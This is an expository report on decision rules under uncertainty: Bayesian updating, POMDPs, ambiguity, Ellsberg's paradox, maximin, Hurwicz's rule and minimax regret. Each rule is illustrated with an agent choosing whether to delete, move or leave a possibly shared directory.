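# Acting safely when the true state of the world is hidden: decision rules, waiting and deferral

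## The decision problem: hidden worlds, evidence and actions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it does not know all the facts their results depend on. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment before the diagnosis is certain, and a robot may start moving without knowing which of three identical-looking corridors it is in. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied such choices, often using different names for the same few concepts.

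In the hard cases, one action does well in the likely situation but causes a disaster in a less likely one. The agent cannot tell which situation it is in, and doing nothing also counts as a choice.

### Worlds, actions and utilities

The statistician Leonard Savage supplied much of the standard vocabulary. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes a man who offers to finish making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage draws a table with a row for each act and a column for each condition of the egg. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five. If he uses the saucer, he has to wash it whether or not the egg is good. Throwing the egg away wastes it only if it is good.

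Savage calls a column a "state of the world", which he defines as a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". This report shortens the term to *world*, meaning one complete description of the facts that affect how good or harmful the available actions are. Exactly one world is true, and the agent does not observe which one.

A second example includes numbers for comparing decision rules. Someone asks an agent to clear a directory on a computer. The directory is either temporary, in which case nobody needs its contents, or shared, in which case other people need them. The agent can delete the contents, move them to a holding folder, or leave them alone. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, counting the effects on everyone who matters, and $u(a,w)$ is the utility of action $a$ in world $w$.

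| Action | Temporary | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −100 |
| Move to a holding folder | +6 | −5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

These values are stipulated. Deleting does the whole job if the directory is temporary but destroys other people's work if it is shared. Moving does most of the job, and if the directory is shared, its users lose some time before they get their files back. The probability that the directory is shared is $p$.

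A directory can be in many more states than the table's two columns show. Savage distinguishes two ways to reduce the possible descriptions to a small table. One merges descriptions by ignoring differences between them, such as who shares the directory and since when, which may not matter to any of the three actions. The other drops a description because the agent regards it as virtually impossible. Merging does no harm as long as the ignored differences don't change the utilities. A shared directory with a fresh backup would need its own column, because the loss from deleting it is far less than 100. Dropping descriptions is riskier, because one of them may describe the true world.

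The table does not represent chance in an action's effects, and it does not need to. The section *Uncertainty* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes uncertainty about the present state from uncertainty about an action's effects, and gives deleting a file as an example of an action whose effect a program may predict exactly. It then notes that an action with random effects can be modelled as one with fixed effects that depend on some unobserved feature. If the description of the world includes that feature, all the uncertainty is about which world is the true one. This is already so in the directory case, where the agent knows what deletion does to the files but not who needs them.

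### Evidence, belief and policy

Before acting, the agent usually sees some evidence about which world is true. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes the problem with four objects: a hidden state, an observation whose probability depends on that state, an action, and a utility that depends on the state and the action. The agent controls only its *policy*, the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each possible observation. Because the policy depends on the true world only through the observation, the agent treats two worlds alike whenever they produce the same evidence.

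The agent's *belief*, or posterior, is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible worlds $w$ after seeing the evidence $e$. Bayes' rule computes these from the prior $P(w)$, the probability of each world before the evidence is seen, and the likelihood $P(e\mid w)$, the probability of seeing that evidence if $w$ is the true world.

$$P(w\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'}P(e\mid w')\,P(w')}$$

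Suppose that the agent starts with $p=0.1$, and that 60% of shared directories and 10% of temporary ones contain a file belonging to another user's account. The agent lists the directory's contents and finds such a file. The numerator for "shared" is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$ and for "temporary" $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, so the new $p$ is $0.06/0.15=0.4$. If the agent had found no such file, the new $p$ would have been $0.04/0.85$, or a little under 0.05.

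Evidence changes the agent's belief only through the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here the ratio is six to one, which turns prior odds of 1:9 into odds of 6:9. Evidence that is equally probable in both worlds has a ratio of one, so it leaves the belief unchanged however much of it the agent collects. A world with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Simeone shows that an agent who maximizes average utility in a known environment loses nothing by discarding the observation once it has computed its posterior belief. The most probable world alone is a much poorer summary. It is "temporary" at both $p=0.1$ and $p=0.4$, even though the world in which the agent could lose 100 is four times as probable at $p=0.4$.

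### Hidden states that change and environments that stay fixed

So far the agent acts once. Over several steps, its actions alter the situation and also bring in new evidence, and the standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

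- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the utility that the agent expects to gain at that step;
- a set of observations, and a function $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and on nothing earlier. If the agent could see the state, the first four components would make an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. In a POMDP it sees only $o$ and has to carry a belief $b$ forward:

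$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with one extra operation. The sum first updates the old belief for the possible effects of the action, and the observation then reweights the result. Kaelbling and colleagues apply it to a row of four cells, the third of which is a goal that the agent recognizes on arrival. The other three look the same. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent begins with a belief of one third in each ordinary cell, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief in cells 1, 2 and 4 becomes 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again, still without seeing the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about its position, even though both observations could have come from any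 ordinary cell.

Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering actions. Any action may change the state, reveal something about it, or both, and a good policy accounts for both effects. Listing a directory changes almost nothing and reveals a lot. Deleting it may also reveal whether it was shared, because other users may complain.

In the row of cells, the hidden thing moves. Whether a directory is shared does not change because the agent looks at it or empties it. That kind of ignorance is about a fixed environment, and researchers model it as a *latent MDP*. In the version of Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, nature draws one of $M$ MDPs at the start of an episode, the $m$-th with probability $w_m$, and never tells the agent which. All $M$ have the same states and actions but may differ in their transitions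 and rewards. The agent sees the ordinary state $s_t$ and the reward $r_t$, and updates its belief about the index $m$ alone:

$$b_{t+1}(m)\;\propto\; b_t(m)\;T_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;R_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Including the environment's label $m$ in the hidden state turns the fixed environment into a POMDP. In the construction from *GEC* (2022), the hidden state is the pair $(s,m)$, the observation is $s$, and the starting probability of a pair is $w_m$ times the probability that environment $m$ starts in $s$. The transitions move $s $ by the rules of environment $m$ and never change $m$. In the directory case, $s$ is the visible list of files and $m$ is "temporary" or "shared". The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the idea to work on dual control in the 1960s, which treated a system's unknown parameters as unobservable states.

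The rewriting puts both problems under one theory, but a fixed index has some properties that a general hidden state lacks. One is that evidence about it doesn't lose weight with age. A second sign of sharing, independent of the first and equally strong, would raise the odds from 6:9 to 36:9 and $p$ to 0.8, however long ago the first one came. If directories could change from temporary to shared overnight, yesterday's listing would count for less.

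The rewriting does not make the problem easy. Kwon and colleagues prove that an agent which must learn the $M$ environments from experience may need on the order of $(SA)^M$ episodes to find even an approximately optimal policy, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. This number grows exponentially with the number of candidate environments, even for some problems in which every transition is deterministic. A polynomial number of episodes suffices when the environments behave differently enough to tell apart and the agent has a good initial estimate.

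The update multiplies by $T_m$ and $R_m$, so the agent must already have a model of each candidate. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats an agent without these models. The environment switches among $m$ modes, and the agent knows neither the switching probabilities nor how each mode responds to actions. The problem can still be written as a POMDP, but the agent cannot compute the belief. For any method of guessing the current mode, some model exists in which the guess is right with probability only $1/m$. This is a worst-case result for an agent that knows very little, but the directory agent could face the same problem. Without some idea of how often other people's files turn up in temporary directories, it cannot apply Bayes' rule when it finds one.

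### Known odds, unknown odds and unimagined worlds

The update from 0.1 to 0.4 started from a prior that we took as given. People have long disputed where such a number comes from and whether the agent is entitled to one. The usual terms come from the economist Frank Knight, who used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Later writers often call the second kind *ambiguity* or *Knightian uncertainty*.

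An agent faces risk in Knight's sense if it has a complete record showing that 10% of directories like this one are shared. It does not know whether this one is shared, but it knows the odds, and over many such jobs it could plan for the losses.

Now suppose the record is a sample of 100 earlier directories, drawn independently from the same source, and 10 of them were shared. The true rate may be 10%, 5% or 17%. Simeone gives a bound for two possible states: with 95% confidence, the true probability lies within about 0.15 of the observed frequency after 100 cases, so the agent should keep every $p$ from 0 to about 0.25. After 10,000 cases with the same frequency, the range narrows to between 0.085 and 0.115. In either case the agent holds a *set of priors*, meaning several probability distributions over the same worlds, all kept because the evidence does not single one out. With no sample,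 the set might run from 0 to 1.

Experts who disagree about how to model a problem can also produce a set of candidate models. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) start with several candidate POMDPs, assign them no weights, and look for one policy that performs well even in the worst of them.

Savage would not have accepted unknown probabilities as a separate category. His theory derives personal probabilities from principles of consistent choice, so a consistent person acts as if some definite probability $p$ applied, with or without a record to base it on. Someone who follows Knight can accept this and still question whether an irreversible decision should rest on a probability derived from consistency alone. The rules that average over worlds mostly follow Savage's view, and disagreement with it led to many of the worst-case rules.

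Both positions assume that the list of worlds is complete. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson study agents whose list is incomplete, a condition they call *limited awareness*. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can therefore be unaware of a possibility through absent-mindedness as well as through lacking the concept. In their example, a conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. Her decision table has two worlds: the moth eats the cactus, or it does not. She gives the first a probability of 0.9. The table omits the world in which the moth eats native plants instead. It may also omit actions, such as a targeted chemical treatment. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it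 did eradicate the cactus, but other biological controls there ended badly.

Widening the set of priors does not fix this. Every distribution over "temporary" and "shared" sums to one over those two worlds, which leaves no probability for a directory that nobody shares but that a running program is reading. Formal work often rules the problem out by assumption. For example, *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) explicitly assumes that the true parameters lie in the finite set the agent considers. This assumption is called *realizability*, and many safety guarantees depend on it.

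### Three meanings of "safe"

People who ask for a safe action may be asking for different things, and the directory table is enough to pull them apart.

In the first sense, an action is safe if it is unlikely to do harm. The agent fixes a harm line $h$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and requires that $P(u(a,w)<h)\le\varepsilon$. Engineers and financial analysts often express the same idea as *value-at-risk*, the highest utility that an action reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $p=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.05$, deleting reaches +10 with probability 0.99, so its value-at-risk is +10, the best figure in the table. The possible loss of 100 has no effect on this result. Simeone objects that value-at-risk limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are, and recommends *conditional value-at-risk*, the average utility over the worst $\alpha$ of cases. For deletion, the worst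 5% consists of the 1% that ends at −100 and another 4% at +10, which averages −12.

A different requirement is a good worst case, meaning that $u(a,w)$ stays above some floor in every world on the list, however improbable. Deleting has a worst case of −100 whether $p$ is 0.4 or one in a million, while moving has a worst case of −5 and leaving has 0. The result therefore depends on which worlds are on the list. If an agent removes "shared" as too implausible, deletion's worst case changes from −100 to +10.

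In the third, comparative sense, an action is safe if it turns out no worse than some reference. The reference is either a *fallback*, an action the agent treats as acceptable in every world, or the choice a *mentor* would have made. Some versions require the action to be no worse in each world, and others only on average or in the long run. If leaving is the fallback and the comparison is made in each world, moving fails because it yields −5 in the shared world, where leaving yields 0. Moving would still pass a worst-case test with a floor at −10.

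Leaving the files alone scores 0 in both worlds in this table, but real fallbacks can be worse. The conservationist's status quo, for example, is a countryside full of prickly pear. The standard changes again when the agent is compared with a mentor. A mentor who knows which directories are shared would delete the files in the temporary world and leave them in the shared one, scoring +10 and 0. An agent that always leaves the files alone scores 10 less than this mentor in the temporary world. A careless mentor who deletes everything scores +10 and −100. An agent that copies the careless mentor is perfectly safe in the third sense, even though it destroys everyone's files in the shared world.

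## Averaging over the possible worlds

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize *expected utility*. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility in every world by the probability of that world and adds the products. It then takes the action with the highest total:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid e)\,u(a,w)$$

In the directory case, where $p$ is the probability that the directory is shared, the three totals are

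$$EU(\text{delete})=10(1-p)-100p=10-110p$$
$$EU(\text{move})=6(1-p)-5p=6-11p$$
$$EU(\text{leave})=0$$

Deleting beats moving when $10-110p>6-11p$, which means $p<4/99$, or about 0.040. Moving beats leaving when $p<6/11$, or about 0.545. So the agent deletes the files when $p$ is below 4/99, moves them when it is between 4/99 and 6/11, and leaves them alone when it is above 6/11.

| $p$ | Delete | Move | Leave | Choice |
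|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | 5.67 | 0 | Delete |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 5.45 | 0 | Move |
| 0.1 | −1 | 4.9 | 0 | Move |
| 0.4 | −34 | 1.6 | 0 | Move |
| 0.8 | −78 | −2.8 | 0 | Leave |

Over a thousand such directories at $p=0.03$, about 30 are shared, and the agent destroys the contents of all 30. By its own scoring, it still does better than if it had moved everything, with 6,700 points against 5,670, because the 4 extra points it gains on each of 970 temporary directories outweigh the 95 extra points it loses on each of the 30 shared ones. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can argue that −100 understates the harm, or that many small conveniences don't make up for a few disasters.

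The choice changes between 0.03 and 0.05, and few people could justify choosing one of those numbers over the other from memory. Wrongly deleting can also lose far more than wrongly moving. If the agent deletes because it believes 0.03, and 5% of such directories are in fact shared, it loses an average of 0.95 per directory compared with moving. If 25% are shared, it loses an average of 20.75. An agent that moves when it should have deleted never loses more than 4.

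Expected utility is linear in $p$, so for a single choice only the average value of $p$ matters. If the agent thinks the rate of sharing is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability, it acts exactly as if it had a complete record showing 5%. Averaging therefore treats Knight's measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty the same, unless the agent can learn more before it acts.

### Why the current belief is enough

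An agent that acts many times builds up a history of actions and observations. If each step has ten possible action-observation pairs, there are $10^t$ possible histories after $t$ steps, and a policy that responded differently to each would soon be too large to write down. In a POMDP, an agent that maximizes expected total reward can discard the history if it keeps its current belief $b$, the probability it gives to each state.

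To see why, work backwards from the last step. There, action $a$ has expected reward $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, and the history affects this only through $b$. One step earlier, the agent also has to know how likely each observation is and which belief it will hold afterwards. The current belief determines both. The probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ is

$$\Pr(o\mid b,a)=\sum_{s'}O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

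and the update rule for POMDPs turns $b$, $a$ and $o$ into the next belief, $b^{a,o}$. With $n$ steps left, the value of the best plan is then

$$V_n(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big]$$

The right-hand side depends on the past only through $b$. The same step works for any $n$, so two histories that end in the same belief have the same best continuation. In the directory case, one sign of sharing raised the agent's probability of sharing from 0.1 to 0.4. If the agent instead finds two such independent signs and then one equally strong sign against sharing, it also ends at 0.4 and should act the same way from then on.

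The argument relies on the model being correct and on each reward depending only on the current state and action. If the computer's owner tolerates one lost directory but not two, the agent has to remember how many it has lost, either separately or as part of the state. The argument also relies on the agent having a single belief to carry forward. An agent with a set of priors has to update every member of the set.

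### Savage's case for a single distribution

So far we have assumed that the agent has a probability for each world. Savage instead starts from the agent's preferences between actions and derives the probabilities from them.

His first postulate, P1, is that preferences form a complete ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, this means that for any two actions the agent ranks one at least as high as the other, and that the rankings are transitive: if it ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$, and $g$ at least as high as $h$, it ranks $f$ at least as high as $h$. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between deleting and moving, but not to leave the two unranked.

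P2 matters most. It requires that if two actions have the same result in some of the worlds, that common result must not affect the choice between them. Suppose we add a third column to the directory table for a locked directory, which none of the actions can change. All three actions then have the same utility in that column. Whether that utility is 0 or −50, the agent's preference between deleting and moving should not change.

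Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gives a rationale for P2, applied here to the directory case. Suppose you would not prefer deleting to moving if you knew the directory was unlocked. If you knew it was locked, you would have no reason to prefer deleting either, because both actions would have the same result. So you should not prefer deleting when you don't know whether it is locked. People usually call P2 the *sure-thing principle*, but Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used the name for a looser idea that motivates both P2 and P3.

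P3 roughly requires the agent to reject any action that does worse than another in some world and better in none. P4 requires the agent's probabilities not to depend on the prizes, so someone who would rather stake $10 on "temporary" than on "shared" should make the same choice with $1,000.

These four postulates are enough for us to infer from a person's bets which events she considers more probable. If she would rather stake a prize on $A$ than on $B$, she considers $A$ more probable. The resulting ordering behaves as probabilities should; for example, if $A$ is more probable than $B$, then "not $A$" is less probable than "not $B$". Assigning numbers requires the further assumption that she can divide the worlds into events as improbable as we like, for instance by adding a long series of coin tosses. Suppose she would rather bet on "shared" than on drawing one of 4 winning balls from an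 urn of 100, but would switch to the urn if it had 5 winning balls. Her $p$ then lies between 0.04 and 0.05. The threshold of 4/99 is also in that interval, so we would need a larger urn to predict whether she deletes.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all of his postulates chooses as if maximizing expected utility under exactly one probability distribution, but the postulates don't determine which distribution. An agent with $p=0.03$ deletes the files and an agent with $p=0.05$ moves them, yet both satisfy every postulate. An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent and still be badly wrong about how many directories are shared.

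The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that the probabilities derived from an agent's preferences need not be the agent's actual beliefs, although it considers the best explanation of such preferences to be that they are. In a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty, the philosopher Seamus Bradley criticizes three arguments for precise probabilities. The first relies on theorems like Savage's. The second, the *Dutch book* argument, is that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money in every world. The third is that degrees of belief that break those laws are needlessly inaccurate.

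### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when he published the best-known challenge to P2. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets:

| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
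| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. He describes preferring I to II and IV to III as a very frequent pattern.

Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be a person's probabilities for the three colors, and let winning have utility $U$ and losing a lower utility $L$. If she maximizes expected utility, preferring I to II means

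$$rU+(b+y)L>bU+(r+y)L\;\Rightarrow\;(r-b)(U-L)>0\;\Rightarrow\;r>b$$

and preferring IV to III means

$$(b+y)U+rL>(r+y)U+bL\;\Rightarrow\;(b-r)(U-L)>0\;\Rightarrow\;b>r$$

No distribution satisfies both. The proof doesn't depend on the number of red balls or the size of the prize. It also holds for any attitude to financial risk, since $U$ and $L$ can be any two numbers with $U>L$. The reverse pattern, II over I and III over IV, fails in the same way.

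The choice between III and IV differs from the choice between I and II only in the yellow column, which pays the same for both bets in each pair. By P2, changing that column should not affect the choice. But it changes which bet has a known chance of winning. Bet I wins with probability 1/3, and bet II with an unknown probability between 0 and 2/3. When yellow also pays, bet III wins with an unknown probability between 1/3 and 1, and bet IV with probability 2/3. People who make the common choices choose the bet with the known chance both times.

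Ellsberg also describes a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. Most people would rather draw from the 50–50 urn whether they are betting on red or on black. If their choices revealed probabilities, red and black would each be more probable in the 50–50 urn than in the other, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to one in each urn. After seeing a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black, people would pay somewhat more to draw from it, but still much less than for the 50–50 urn.

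Ellsberg's questions were hypothetical. He put them to colleagues who knew the theory because he wanted to find out whether they would keep their choices after seeing that the choices conflicted with the postulates. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the postulates. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty and went back to his analysis. Savage was among those who wanted to keep their choices when Ellsberg last tested him, even though the choices violated his own principle.

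Laboratory studies have since found the same pattern in many subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites some experiments in which it was rarer than people usually assume. For a theory of how one should choose, the pattern's frequency matters less than the fact that informed people still endorse it after reflection.

### Mistakes, or a fair response to thin evidence

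Raiffa tried to show that the common choices are a mistake. In his argument, a fair coin decides which bet you hold. Under plan A, heads gives you bet I and tails bet IV. Under plan B, heads gives you bet II and tails bet III. If you prefer I to II and IV to III, plan A gives you the bet you prefer however the coin lands, so it seems you should prefer plan A.

If the ball is red, A wins only on heads and B only on tails. If it is black, A wins only on tails and B only on heads. If it is yellow, both win only on tails. Each plan wins with probability one half whatever the color, so there is no reason to prefer A.

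Bet I can still be better than bet II, and IV better than III, if one denies that preferences between bets carry over to these plans. Bet II does well and bet III badly when there are many black balls, so tossing a coin between them cancels the unknown odds. Ellsberg similarly replied that the coin had changed the problem. But someone who holds plan B will then want to trade away whichever bet the coin assigns, and may pay a fee to do so, even though they had no reason to prefer plan A before the toss.

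One can also defend single distributions by accepting that people make these choices but disputing what the choices show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people answer as if the odds could be rigged. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers you a bet on black probably has reason to expect you to lose, so the offer is evidence about the urn. A person may believe that black balls are scarce when someone offers bet II and that yellow balls are scarce when someone offers bet III. She updates on different evidence each time, so the algebra above, which assumes the same $r$, $b$ and $y$ throughout, doesn't apply to her. This account is plausible for some subjects, but it fits less well with the decision theorists who thought the problem through and took the urn as described.

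Opponents reject the demand for a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* sets out Isaac Levi's view that a person may see her own state of mind clearly and still decline to name a probability, because any exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on her evidence. She keeps a set of distributions instead. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed statistics on this basis. Walley also distinguished not knowing a correct probability, such as the proportion of black balls in an urn, from having an indeterminate belief.

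That distinction affects how the common choices in the urn case can be defended. If the person has a definite $b$ but can't find it by introspection, her choices should fit some distribution in her set, and the algebra shows that the common choices fit none. Poor self-knowledge therefore doesn't make them rational. Anyone who defends them has to say that the belief is indeterminate, as the philosopher Katie Steele has argued.

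Critics of precise probabilities mostly object to completeness. Defenders can reply that the agent must eventually act, so its choice will reveal a ranking anyway. Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided, and slightly improving one option can reveal which state the agent is in. Suppose deleting frees slightly more disk space than the agent thought. An agent that was exactly indifferent between deleting and moving should now delete, but one that was undecided because it had little idea how many directories are shared may still be undecided.

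One could also set $p$ by a rule that gives every possibility equal weight when the evidence favors none. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey was willing to do this. But the result depends on how one lists the possibilities, even when nothing about the directory changes. If the list is "temporary" and "shared", $p$ is 1/2 and the agent moves the files. Splitting "shared" into "shared within the team" and "shared outside it" raises $p$ to 2/3, and the agent leaves the files where they are.

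The boundaries of a set of distributions are also arbitrary. The range from 0 to about 0.25 for a sample of 100 directories comes from a 95% confidence level, and a 99% level would widen it. Still, the dispute affects the agent's action only when the range contains a threshold. The range for 100 directories contains the threshold of 4/99, so the agent needs either a single number or a rule for sets of priors, such as judging each action by its least favorable distribution. The narrower range for 10,000 directories, 0.085 to 0.115, contains no threshold, so moving has the highest expected utility throughout.

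### Rare catastrophes and faulty inputs

People sometimes object that averaging ignores unlikely disasters. It does count them, in proportion to how bad they are. If deleting a shared directory has utility $-L$ instead of −100, the agent deletes only when

$$p<\frac{4}{L-1}$$

The threshold is about 0.004 for a loss of 1,000 and about 0.0004 for a loss of 10,000. Value-at-risk, by contrast, does not change with the size of a sufficiently rare loss. So an agent that averages correctly has a strong reason to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, and its dangerous mistakes come from the inputs to the average.

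One such input is the prior. The larger the loss, the smaller the probabilities that the agent has to estimate accurately, and records are least informative about small probabilities. Suppose that none of 10,000 earlier directories was shared. At 95% confidence, the rate of sharing could still be as high as about 0.0003. For a loss of 100,000, the threshold is 0.00004, so the true rate could be above or below it. Whether the agent deletes then depends on its prior, and a consistent agent may have almost any prior.

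Errors in the utilities do similar damage. We can rewrite the condition for deleting as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(L-5)<4$$

which multiplies the odds of the bad world by the extra loss from deleting there. Underestimating that extra loss by half has the same effect on the choice as underestimating the odds by half. Suppose the agent is right that $p=0.1$ but enters −40 for a destroyed directory when the harm is really −100. It calculates 5.0 for deleting and 4.9 for moving, and deletes. The true expected utility of deleting is −1. More evidence about who uses the directory would not reveal this error, because the agent's mistake is about how much those people would lose.

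The third input is the list of worlds. The agent at $p=0.03$ deletes the files, with an expected utility of 6.7. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a running program is reading the directory, and that deleting or moving the files would crash it, with a utility of −1,000. With probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the expected utility is −3.4 for deleting and −4.39 for moving, so the agent should leave the files alone. An agent that doesn't have the running program on its list still calculates 6.7 for deleting, and deletes the files.

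## Worst-case and regret rules

An agent that averages over possible worlds needs a probability for each one. A record of 100 earlier directories was too small to settle whether to delete or move the files. Around 1950, statisticians and economists proposed several rules that need no probabilities, and later writers added rules that need only a range of probabilities. These rules lead to conflicting choices about the directory.

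### Maximin and Hurwicz's rule

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each action by its worst outcome. Under *maximin*, the agent takes the action whose worst outcome is best:

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{w}\,u(a,w)$$

Wald counted losses instead of utilities, so statisticians often call the same rule minimax. In the directory case, the best of the three worst outcomes is the 0 for leaving the files alone, so a maximin agent leaves them alone whether $p$ is 0.03 or any other value. The rule is almost as insensitive to gains as it is to $p$. If moving the files gained a million points when the directory was temporary and lost a hundredth of a point when it was shared, the agent would still leave them alone.

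In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise for people whose evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. The agent chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the best outcome, gives the rest to the worst outcome, and maximizes

$$H(a)=\alpha\max_{w}u(a,w)+(1-\alpha)\min_{w}u(a,w)$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is maximin. In the directory case, deleting scores $110\alpha-100$, moving scores $11\alpha-5$ and leaving scores 0. The agent leaves the files if $\alpha$ is below 5/11, moves them if it is between 5/11 and 95/99, and deletes them above that. These thresholds match those for expected utility with $p$ replaced by $1-\alpha$, but only because neither deleting nor moving does better in the shared world than in the temporary one. Finding another user's file in the directory doesn't change $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ describes the agent's optimism.

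Hurwicz was more interested in a general result about rules that use only the best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version with four conditions:

- Preferences are transitive, and every action is as good as itself.
- An action that is at least as good in every world is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every world is better overall.
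- Only the utilities matter, regardless of which worlds they occur in.
- If neither of two actions distinguishes between two worlds, merging those worlds doesn't change the preference between the actions.

Suppose we split "shared" into "shared with a backup" and "shared without one". Deleting now then has the utilities $(10, x, -100)$, where $x$ is between $-100$ and $10$. The actions $(10,10,-100)$ and $(-100,-100,10)$ each have the same utility in the first two worlds, so we can merge those worlds and compare $(10,-100)$ with $(-100,10)$. These differ only in order, so the two actions are equally good. Reordering also makes $(-100,-100,10)$ as good as $(10,-100,-100)$. So $(10,10,-100)$ and $(10,-100,-100)$ are equally good, and $(10,x,-100)$, which lies between them in every world, must be as good as both. The agent therefore can't care whether a backup would prevent nearly all of the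 damage or none of it.

One can defend this as following from complete ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about which world is true also doesn't know whether "shared with a backup" is a large part of the possibilities or a tiny one. But few agents are that ignorant, and the conditions are close to contradicting each other. If we add that an action must be strictly better when it is better in one world and no worse in any other, then $(10,10,-100)$ has to beat $(10,-100,-100)$, even though the two are equally good by the argument above. A follow-up, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), develops a broader rule in which intermediate outcomes can count.

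### Minimax regret and the menu of actions

A maximin agent's choice can also depend on things it can't influence. Suppose its employer will receive a payment worth 7 points if the directory is shared, whatever the agent does with the files. The utilities in the shared world rise to −93 for deleting, 2 for moving and 7 for leaving, and the worst outcomes become −93, 2 and 0. The agent now moves the files instead of leaving them.

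Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that avoids this. For each world, the agent computes its *regret*, the gap between the best outcome available there and the outcome of the chosen action. It then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$r(a,w)=\max_{a'}u(a',w)-u(a,w),\qquad \min_{a}\,\max_{w}\,r(a,w)$$

In the original table the best available outcome is 10 if the directory is temporary and 0 if it is shared.

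| Action | Regret if temporary | Regret if shared | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 10 |

*Minimax regret* therefore favors moving the files. The extra 7 points would not change the regrets, because they would raise the best outcome in the shared world by as much as all the others. If the agent may choose at random, it can do slightly better by moving the files with probability 10/11 and leaving them with probability 1/11. Its expected regret is then 50/11, or about 4.5, in either world.

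Regret compares each action with the best alternative, so it depends on which alternatives exist. Suppose the agent can also tell everyone who uses the computer that someone wants the directory cleared. If the directory is shared, its owners make an overdue backup, worth +8. If it is temporary, many people stop working to check on files they don't need, worth −10.

| Action | Regret if temporary | Regret if shared | Largest regret |
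|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Move | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Leave | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Alert everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The agent now leaves the files where they are. It doesn't send the alert, and the results of moving and leaving haven't changed. But the option of sending the alert raises the best possible outcome in the shared world to 8, which increases the largest regret for moving from 5 to 13.

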